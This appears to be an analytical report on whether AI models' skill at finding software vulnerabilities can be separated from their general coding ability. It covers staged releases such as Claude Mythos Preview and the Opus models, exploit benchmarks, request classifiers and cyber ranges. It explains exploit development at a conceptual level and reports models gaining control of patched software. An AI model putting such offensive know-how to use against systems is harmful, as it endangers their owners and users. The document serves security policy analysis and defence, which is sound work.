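# Separating vulnerability-finding skill from general coding ability in staged AI releases

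## Why finding software flaws is close to ordinary programming

Many programmers now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write and repair software. The same models can search software for security flaws, and the strongest can turn those flaws into working attacks. When a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI finishes a stronger model, it therefore has to decide who gets it and when. Staged release means giving a model or a capability to a limited group first and to others later. Ideally, the developer would sell a general model, one meant for all kinds of work including programming, and stage only its strongest attack skills. Whether that can work depends on how far a model's hacking skill can be separated from its programming skill.

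### Flaws, fixes and ways of searching

Programmers write source code, which is readable text in a language such as C or Python. For many languages, a compiler translates the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but that people find very hard to follow. Companies often ship only the binary. Reverse engineering means working back from a binary to something like the source.

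A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as running commands on the machine. Many vulnerabilities are plain bugs, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident or exploit on purpose. A vulnerability does no harm by itself. According to IEEE, the engineers' professional body, someone has to be able to reach it and exploit it.

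A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix for it exists. When they learn of the flaw, they write a patch, a change to the code that removes it. Once they publish the patch, the flaw is called an "N-day", and it remains on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical account from Anthropic, consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug". Anyone who can read code can compare the versions before and after the patch and see what changed.

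Fuzzing, a long-established way to search for flaws, means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. It needs no understanding of the program, and it misses some flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that went unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed very heavily. The flaw began as a harmless oddity in code from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it, a routine programming task.

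A language model on its own only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Carlini and colleagues used a very simple one. They put a program and its source code in a sealed container with no internet connection, started Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability. The model then followed the same steps as in ordinary debugging: it read the code, guessed at what might be wrong, ran the program to check the guess, added debugging code where useful, and wrote a report.

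The overlap looks similar outside the laboratories. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes how Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, used a coding agent to study a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Asking the model to examine the patch and identify the flaw failed. MacPherson then guided the agent through setting up a local test environment, working out where outside input enters, and fuzzing. Within a week, this process found previously unknown vulnerabilities. The human guidance clearly mattered, but the tool was a product for programmers.

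### A copy without a length check

Suppose a server sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a customer's name (a byte holds roughly one letter). When a message arrives, the program copies the whole name into that space without checking that it fits. For years every customer has a short name and the program works. Then somebody sends a 100-byte name, and the last 36 bytes overwrite the next section of memory, which holds data that another part of the program needs.

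Security people call this a buffer overflow. The mistake is old but still common. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, and the FBI jointly warned that attackers were using such flaws to break into systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive's summary of the warning, the flaws can corrupt data, cause crashes, expose secrets and let attackers run their own code remotely. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* recommends memory-safe languages where feasible, since these manage memory for the programmer. Operating systems and browsers are still written largely in C and C++, which leave that work to the programmer.

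A programmer fixing the server after a complaint that it crashes on long names has to trace where the name comes from, find out how much room the program has set aside for it, and check whether an earlier line already limits its length. An attacker looking for a way in has to work out the same things from the same code. The programmer then adds a length check before the copy and, if she is careful, writes a test that sends an overlong name and confirms that the server keeps running. Anyone who runs that test against the old version can crash the server on demand.

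A programmer fixing a reported bug can start from a complaint that points to the right part of the program, while someone looking for unknown flaws has to search all of it. But programmers also review code without a complaint to guide them, and a competent reviewer should be able to spot a missing length check.

Real cases are usually subtler. Carlini and colleagues describe one in the operating system FreeBSD, where the programmers had written a length check but set its limit larger than the space available. The mistake remained for 17 years. Other flaws involve no memory error. For example, a login page may let someone in without a password because the code doesn't do what its designers intended. Fuzzers are poor at finding these flaws because nothing crashes. Finding them requires understanding what the code is for, and a model that lacks that understanding will not be much good at writing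 features either.

### What an exploit adds

Crashing the server is easier than making it carry out an attacker's instructions. For that, the attacker must control which memory the extra bytes overwrite and what they put there, while keeping the program running. Modern systems include defences designed to make this hard. One places code and data at unpredictable locations, so an attacker who can write to memory does not know what the write will hit. Getting round it typically takes another flaw that reveals where things are. Carlini and colleagues note that a single vulnerability often permits just one forbidden action, such as reading or writing memory, which is not very useful alone when all the defences are on. Attackers therefore chain several flaws together. This requires detailed knowledge of memory layouts and of the gaps each defence leaves, which a programmer who builds online shops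 may never need.

Vulnerability discovery means finding flaws, whether or not anyone shows that they can be exploited. Exploit development means turning one or more known flaws into a working exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, warns against conflating the two, and the evidence supports this. Carlini and colleagues reported 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. But when they had the same model build exploits from vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

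Exploit development also has levels of difficulty. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and records how far it gets with each: reaching the faulty code, reproducing a crash, reading and writing memory at will, redirecting the program, and finally running code of the attacker's choice. Two government bodies ran the test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the final stage, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

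Defenders and attackers both use discovery and exploitation. Carlini and colleagues might have concluded from the source code that a standard defence made the FreeBSD flaw harmless, and only trying to exploit it showed otherwise. Epoch AI adds that a model able to build exploits raises fewer false alarms, because a working exploit proves the flaw is real. So defenders lose something when a developer withholds exploit development. Attackers probably lose more, because published patches already show them where many flaws are, but they still need the exploits.

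### Four points of restriction

A developer can hold back a capability during training, by withholding the whole model, through the product built around the model, or at each request. Each approach works only under certain conditions.

A developer can restrict hacking skill in training by leaving out security exercises, or by altering the finished model so that it loses what it learned, a technique called unlearning. This works only if hacking skill depends on something removable that programming does not also need. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, it must also be hard for others to train the skill back in. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, acknowledges that a fuller test of offensive ability would include such malicious retraining.

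Withholding the whole model is attractive mainly because it does not require the skills to be separable. But those given access must fix important software before a rival releases an equal model, and the lag can be as short as four months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 is a model with public weights that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Meanwhile, everyone without access to the withheld model also goes without its better programming.

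In the product, the developer can limit whether an agent runs code, reaches the network, or works for hours unattended. OpenAI's safety documentation for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex lists sandboxing (confining the agent to a sealed-off area) and configurable network access as product-level protections, separate from any changes to the model itself. Such limits hold back hacking skill only if hacking depends on tools that ordinary programming can do without, and if customers cannot access the model directly and build their own scaffold.

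The evidence on the first of those conditions is not encouraging. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures one component of vulnerability discovery, predicting which inputs will make a real C or C++ program reach a chosen point in its code. Feedback on their attempts raised agents' average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. Cutting off feedback would reduce a would-be attacker's performance by about half, but it would also badly hamper programmers, who need to see what their code does when it runs. Other parts of the scaffold seem to matter less. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), four models looked for known flaws in 21 files, with and without extra context from a code-analysis tool. The context helped each model find one or two more flaws. Without it, the weakest model found 4 and the strongest found 17.

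A developer can restrict a model's use request by request, either by training the model to refuse or by having a classifier, a smaller automated system, block what looks harmful. Both methods need the purpose to be clear from the request, and often it is not. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to patch the code or to break into it. OpenAI's trusted access programme loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, so it relies partly on judging people instead of requests. A request for a working exploit is easier to recognise than a request for a careful code review, so restriction by request should be more practical for exploit development than for discovery.

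### By-product or targeted training

Restriction in training raises a question that researchers and developers have not settled: where does hacking skill come from?

The by-product hypothesis holds that skill at finding vulnerabilities comes from getting better at code and reasoning in general. The server example makes this plausible, at least for discovery. Developers have also reported observations that support it. Anthropic says the skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld in April 2026, emerged without explicit training, and OpenAI wrote of general improvements that "translate to capability jumps" in cybersecurity. Security training also seems to improve general coding. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained models to write secure code and found that they improved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing ordinary bugs. If the hypothesis is right, leaving out security exercises at most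 delays the skill, and removing the skill afterwards damages programming ability.

One weakness is that outsiders cannot inspect the training data. "Not explicitly trained" is also a loose standard, because public code contains many security patches, often with explanations, and a model can learn a lot about security from them without anyone planning it.

The targeted-training hypothesis holds that strong hacking depends substantially on practice at hacking. This certainly seems true of people, since plenty of excellent programmers could not write a browser exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents the first model that the company directly trained to identify vulnerabilities. The model scored 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string as the prize, up from its predecessor's 67.4%. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software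 engineering, rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%, but its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests general work at a command line, rose from 64.0% to 77.3%. Better command-line work could account for much of the gain in hacking, so the small change on SWE-Bench Pro does not show that hacking skill improved by itself.

Security training is not enough on its own. *Antares* (2026) reviews earlier small models trained on security texts, which classified and reasoned well but could not navigate a real codebase or run commands in it. Kimi K3 may have failed at the top of ExploitBench because it is a weaker model overall or because it had less practice.

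Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that the company deliberately kept cyber tasks out of that model's training, and that the model still came close to the stronger Claude Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind at exploiting them. Taken at face value, this suggests that skill at finding vulnerabilities comes with general ability, while developing exploits requires something more. Mythos Preview complicates this reading because, by Anthropic's account, it acquired both skills without explicit training.

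## Claude Mythos Preview, a general model withheld because of its hacking skill

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model up to then, and said it did not plan to sell it to the general public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners that would get the model instead, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. They were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws and fix what they found. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

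Anthropic expected models with similar skills to spread before long. Carlini and colleagues explained that the company wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before that happened. Withholding the model held back its programming skill along with its hacking skill.

Anthropic hoped to sell models of this class eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could recognise and block the most dangerous outputs. Its *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, gives an early outline of them. Classifiers sort cyber requests into three groups: uses that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; exploit development, which has some legitimate uses but can do great harm; and vulnerability detection, which is usually legitimate. For the Glasswing partners, Anthropic only monitored these uses. In a general release, it planned to block the first group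 entirely and exploit development in many or most cases. It mentioned no plan to block vulnerability detection, so the restrictions would roughly separate finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them.

### What everyone else went without

Mythos Preview's lead in ordinary programming was large. The scores below, all percentages, come from the System Card.

| Test | Kind of work | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
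|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing ordinary bugs | 93.9 | 80.8 | not reported |
| SWE-bench Pro | harder repairs across several files | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line tasks | 82 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
| OSWorld | operating a desktop computer | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| USAMO 2026 | olympiad mathematics proofs | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 |

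On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview failed 22% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 failed 47%. To check whether memorised answers explained the gains on the SWE-bench tests, Anthropic removed problems the model might have seen in training, and its lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. With Mythos Preview withheld, people who could buy GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model at the time, lost little in mathematics or science but had no real substitute for its programming ability.

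The partners' terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, so a bank in Project Glasswing was allowed to use Mythos Preview to harden its payment system but not to build a new one. Anthropic's own staff had no such limit. They had been using early versions since 24 February, which gave the company months of general use from a model that neither its own customers nor its competitors' could buy. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks its overall research progress sped up by less than a factor of two, since experiments also need computing power.

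### From crashes to control

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic report from May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say their biggest worry before the announcement was Mythos Preview's ability to turn single flaws into useful building blocks and combine them into a complete attack. Older models could find plenty of flaws but mostly got stuck after that.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test shows the difference well. OSS-Fuzz is a long-running project that fuzzes important open-source software, and Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand of the programs in it. These programs have roughly 7,000 entry points, where they take in outside data. Each model gets one run at each entry point. Carlini and colleagues grade the worst crash from each run on five tiers of severity, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier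 5.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, though it is smaller and cheaper. Each model reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a few at tiers 3 and 4. It reached tier 5 on ten targets, all fully patched.

The older models each caused around 250 to 275 crashes across the two lowest tiers, so Mythos Preview crashed programs a little more than twice as often. Mythos Preview also reached tier 5 ten times, which the older models never did. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is still a low rate, but an attacker who doesn't much mind which target they break into can make 7,000 runs. The targets had every available patch, so their users had no update to install against these attacks. Anthropic later reused the test to compare general models that it had given less cyber training.

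The most quoted result comes from Carlini and colleagues, who repeated a Firefox experiment in which Opus 4.6 had built two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview built 181 and gained partial control another 29 times. In a formal version of the test, with 250 trials, Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so the 181 exploits should not be read as 181 different ways into Firefox. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when those two bugs were removed. Across the trials with and without them, it used four distinct bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 managed that with only one, unreliably. The test also left out the sandbox that normally separates the browser from the rest of the computer.

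Other results suggest that users needed little expertise. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete exploit by morning. Given 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder ones took under a day and cost less than $2,000. These exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take it over. Mythos Preview also found kernel flaws that an attacker could reach remotely, but after several thousand scans of the code it could not exploit any of them.

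In April, nearly all of this evidence came from Anthropic's own tests. By May, academics had built two new tests hard enough to be informative. Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice on 21. Only one other model on the leaderboard did so, on two flaws and with a proprietary scaffold. A program did the scoring, and the researchers verified the transcripts.

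The other academic test, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched flaws in open-source programs, Chrome's engine and the Linux kernel. With two hours for each flaw and the standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended. Including runs that got in through a different flaw raises its total to 226. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 15 and 36. Mythos Preview's share is low partly because some of the flaws don't allow this kind of attack. Cheng and colleagues told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% do.

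Anthropic also reran its own test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The test used 12 real thefts from 2026, too recent to be in any of the models' training data. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited the contracts in all 12 cases and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on an organisation, which none of the tests above covers. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding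 in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates an industrial control system.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the same model's development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts at each, chance could account for some of the difference between three successes and six. The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because the attacker starts with a foothold inside, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

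### Emerged or trained

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. On its project page, Anthropic likewise calls the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result" of its broader ability with software.

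The rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model on hacking tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Hacking suits this method unusually well. Even when an exploit is hard to write, a program can easily check it by testing whether the attacker's code ran, and models have an enormous amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic also already had sealed environments in which its models practised ordinary programming, so adding security tasks would have been a small step. This explanation is an inference from how other sudden jumps in AI came about, made without inside information. In competition mathematics, for example, developers built training tasks of exactly the kind at which their models then improved.

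The benchmark scores are consistent with either targeted training or general improvement. Mythos Preview improved enormously at exploits, a lot at programming and only slightly on science questions. These uneven gains look like the result of targeted training, though Opus 4.6 already scored 91.3% on the science questions, which left little room to improve. Scores also rose sharply on two tests unrelated to hacking, from 42.3% to 97.6% on mathematics proofs and from 38.7% to 80.0% on following links through very long inputs. The model may have become better at nearly everything, or Anthropic may have trained it on mathematics and long inputs too. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers and keeps the details confidential.

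Ordinary programming practice could also have taught some of the skill without counting as explicit training. If the training included thousands of tasks that required the model to reproduce a reported crash and then repair the code, most people would call that programming practice, but it would teach much of what tier 1 of the OSS-Fuzz test requires. Then Anthropic's statement would be true, and the rival explanation would be at least half right.

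Anthropic could clear up most of this by publishing the kinds of tasks it used in reinforcement learning and how many of them rewarded a crash or an exploit. A proper experiment would train two copies of a model from the same starting point with the same computing power, but leave security tasks out of one copy's training. If that copy programmed just as well but reached only about tier 3, the security tasks would be the cause. If both copies reached tier 5, the by-product hypothesis would be much more plausible. An easier check would use AISI's two checkpoints. The later one did better on both ranges, and Anthropic knows what training the model received in between.

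Outsiders can only compare finished models. Claude Opus 5 was trained without cyber tasks and lags in exploit development, which favours the explanation that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from targeted training. But Mythos-class models are also larger than Opus models, and size may account for part of the gap. If a small open model trained on hacking tasks matched Mythos Preview, that would prove the method works, but not that Anthropic had used it.

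If the skill came from practice at hacking, Anthropic could have left that practice out and sold the rest of the model in April. Rivals could also copy the training fairly quickly, because it requires well-built practice tasks more than a bigger model. If the skill came with general ability, every developer that builds an equally good programming model will also build an equally dangerous one, even without intending to. In either case, a company that withholds its model gains little time before others can match it.

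### GPT-5.5 and the size of the jump

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic's announcement. It scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and no catastrophe followed. Sceptics took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the sceptics were partly right about vulnerability discovery but mostly wrong about exploits.

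For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but Mythos Preview also leads GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

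The apparent tie had two causes. Some testers had used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners had the stronger one. AISI's results fit this explanation, since GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the early checkpoint. Many of the older benchmarks had also become too easy, and a test can't show which of two models is better when both score near the maximum.

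The evidence on discovery is less clear. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. A model much better at finding bugs could explain the increase, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, and a large increase in searching would turn up more flaws even with an older model. No public benchmark of discovery was still hard enough to separate the two effects.

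The best single case for the sceptics is curl, a data-transfer tool that is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it has unusually few flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

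The gap narrows further when cost is considered. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports a comparison by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, on its own benchmark. Mythos Preview found roughly 11 vulnerabilities for each one it missed and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5, which are success rates of around 92% and 88%. XBOW added that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

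Once people could buy GPT-5.5, withholding Mythos Preview denied attackers only what it could do better than GPT-5.5. Its advantage in finding vulnerabilities seems to have been small, and an attacker could often have made up for it by spending more. Its advantage in writing exploits for hardened software such as Chrome was large, at least until another developer caught up. So Anthropic's restraint probably delayed attackers somewhat in developing exploits and very little in finding vulnerabilities. The delay would have been shorter if OpenAI's model had been slightly stronger, which Anthropic could not control. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence of what would have happened if a model better at writing exploits had been on general sale. Epoch AI thinks that wide availability of Mythos-level skills would have forced everyone to patch much faster to avoid a big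 increase in successful attacks.

### Nine weeks

The public got the general abilities on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with cyber safeguards, on general sale. The same day, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to the vetted partners. It kept the full hacking skill restricted after that, and in October it moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

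The partners gained the most. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Fixing them was slower. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself had found, and by June the company regarded checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. Its disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ran until 20 August, ten weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. The nine weeks between 7 April and that release were hardly enough to get most of the fixes written and installed.

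Some defenders barely had a head start. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, and they had a week at most before the general release. The short head start matters less if the safeguards on Fable 5 worked, because attackers would still have lacked the exploit skill and defenders would have kept their lead. The value of the nine weeks therefore depends heavily on how good those safeguards were.

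The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes an earlier proposal by Anthropic that would have brought the total to about 120 organisations. US officials objected, citing security and a possible shortage of computing power. A developer that stages a release this way may no longer be able to decide the stages alone.

Developers outside the programme went nine weeks without a much better coding model. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, called this the bad news for anyone who was not a trusted partner. Small companies and volunteer maintainers also have software to defend. Maintainers could apply for access, but most organisations had to use one of Anthropic's Opus models or a competitor's model. The Decoder also reported that Anthropic was blocking access for China and apparently for the EU.

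Withholding the model also created risks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project. That also gave thieves a stronger reason to target the model's weights. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that, despite the restriction, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through private channels shortly after the limited release.

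Cyber risk was the main reason Anthropic gave for withholding the model, but not the only one on record. The System Card attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cyber skills, and a footnote adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous models, did not require it. In March, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left in a public data store. The draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. It also set out the plan to give defenders early access because of the cyber risk, so Anthropic did not invent the security argument in April to cover for high costs.

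It is unclear how much cost mattered. When officials raised the question of computing power, a spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The prices suggest that the answer may be less simple. After their credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 and $50 respectively. Anthropic may have since found a cheaper way to run such models, or it may have set the first price high because so few customers could buy access.

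Some also suspect that the "too dangerous to release" warning was advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with the cynics, pointing out that the public got a version of the model only two months after the warning. The exploit results make it hard to dismiss the warning as mere marketing, although it could be both accurate and good for sales.

The timing of the general release is harder to explain. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a safe release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later Fable 5 was on sale. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, attributed the release to greater confidence in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Building and testing such safeguards takes longer than a week, so Anthropic must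 have had most of them on 2 June. Either it did not yet consider them good enough, or it was willing to launch with safeguards below the standard it had just described.

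## Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, general models given less cyber training

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit the hacking skill its Opus models gained in training. It sold these models to everyone and kept its Mythos models for vetted partners. Opus is the company's regular high-end line and is popular for programming, so Anthropic would have lost customers if limiting hacking skill had also damaged coding ability.

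### Opus 4.7 and a reduction of unknown size

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic had promised to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, and Opus 4.7 was the first such model. In the launch post, the company wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Reducing a skill differentially means lowering it more than other skills, ideally without affecting the others.

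Anthropic did not say what method it used. It could have filtered security writing out of the training data, dropped hacking exercises, or trained the model to fail at them. The choice matters because dropping exercises only stops the skill from growing, while training against it might also damage knowledge that programming needs. The phrase "experimented with efforts" also leaves open whether the efforts worked.

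If reducing cyber training worked, coding should have improved much more than hacking between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder described the gain in coding as "a big leap", and the model also went from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. CyberGym, a common hacking benchmark at the time, tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on it, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, according to the blogger jcmunera.

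The cyber score rose by 6.5 points, which, taken at face value, means the experiment at most slowed the growth in cyber skill. But the two figures come from separate rounds of testing, and a change of settings between rounds can move a score like this by several points. Opus 4.7 may have been slightly better than its predecessor or no better, but a large drop looks unlikely.

Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the same test, and jcmunera calls the ten-point gap between it and Opus 4.7 intentional. Some of that gap would have existed anyway. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, and a model that is weaker at most things will usually be weaker at hacking too.

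Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute's external tests. On expert-level tasks from a suite that covers reverse engineering, web attacks and exploitation, Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the time, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 had beaten GPT-5.4 by 73.1% to 66.3%. The reversal could mean that Anthropic held back the harder skills and left the reproduction of known flaws mostly alone, or simply that the two companies' models have different strengths. The four-point gap on the institute's tasks is also small.

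### Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Opus 4.8 was only slightly better at hacking than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic called it "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview", according to CyberScoop. It was worse than Mythos Preview at both finding and exploiting flaws. In a comparison by R&D World, Opus 4.8 failed to score on 61.5% of the targets in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, against 23.3% for Mythos Preview, and it wrote full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of trials, against 70.8%. A generally weaker model would show the same pattern, so Opus 4.8 is poor evidence that anyone can separate vulnerability-finding skill from general coding ability.

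Opus 5, released on 24 July, is a much better test because it codes very well. Anthropic's launch post called it the new state of the art on evaluations of coding and office work. In the system card, Anthropic says the model's cyber skill likely comes from general improvement. The card also contains the results below, which Anthropic obtained with the safeguards switched off.

| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
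|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | targets with at least a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | targets with full control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | trials with at least partial control, out of 250 | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox 147 | trials with a full exploit, out of 250 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench | full exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
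| CyScenarioBench | multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 closed almost all of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in causing crashes. It closed three quarters of the gap on ExploitBench, a little over half on full Firefox exploits, about 40% on CyScenarioBench and less than a third on full control in OSS-Fuzz. These results support Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 lags behind Mythos 5 in exploiting flaws better than they support its claim that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 in finding them.

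### How well the tests separate finding from exploiting

The claim about finding flaws rests mostly on OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic had changed since April. The July version uses about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects, where some input is known to cause a crash at each entry point. The model gets a fully patched build and one entry point, with no hint about where a flaw might be. A memory crash scores 0.2. The score rises if the model can write to memory, rises again if it can choose the address, and again if it can choose both the address and the value. It reaches 1.0 if the model redirects the program. Opus 5 scored 1.0 on four targets and 0.8 on six more. Opus 4.8's highest score was 0.6, on one target.

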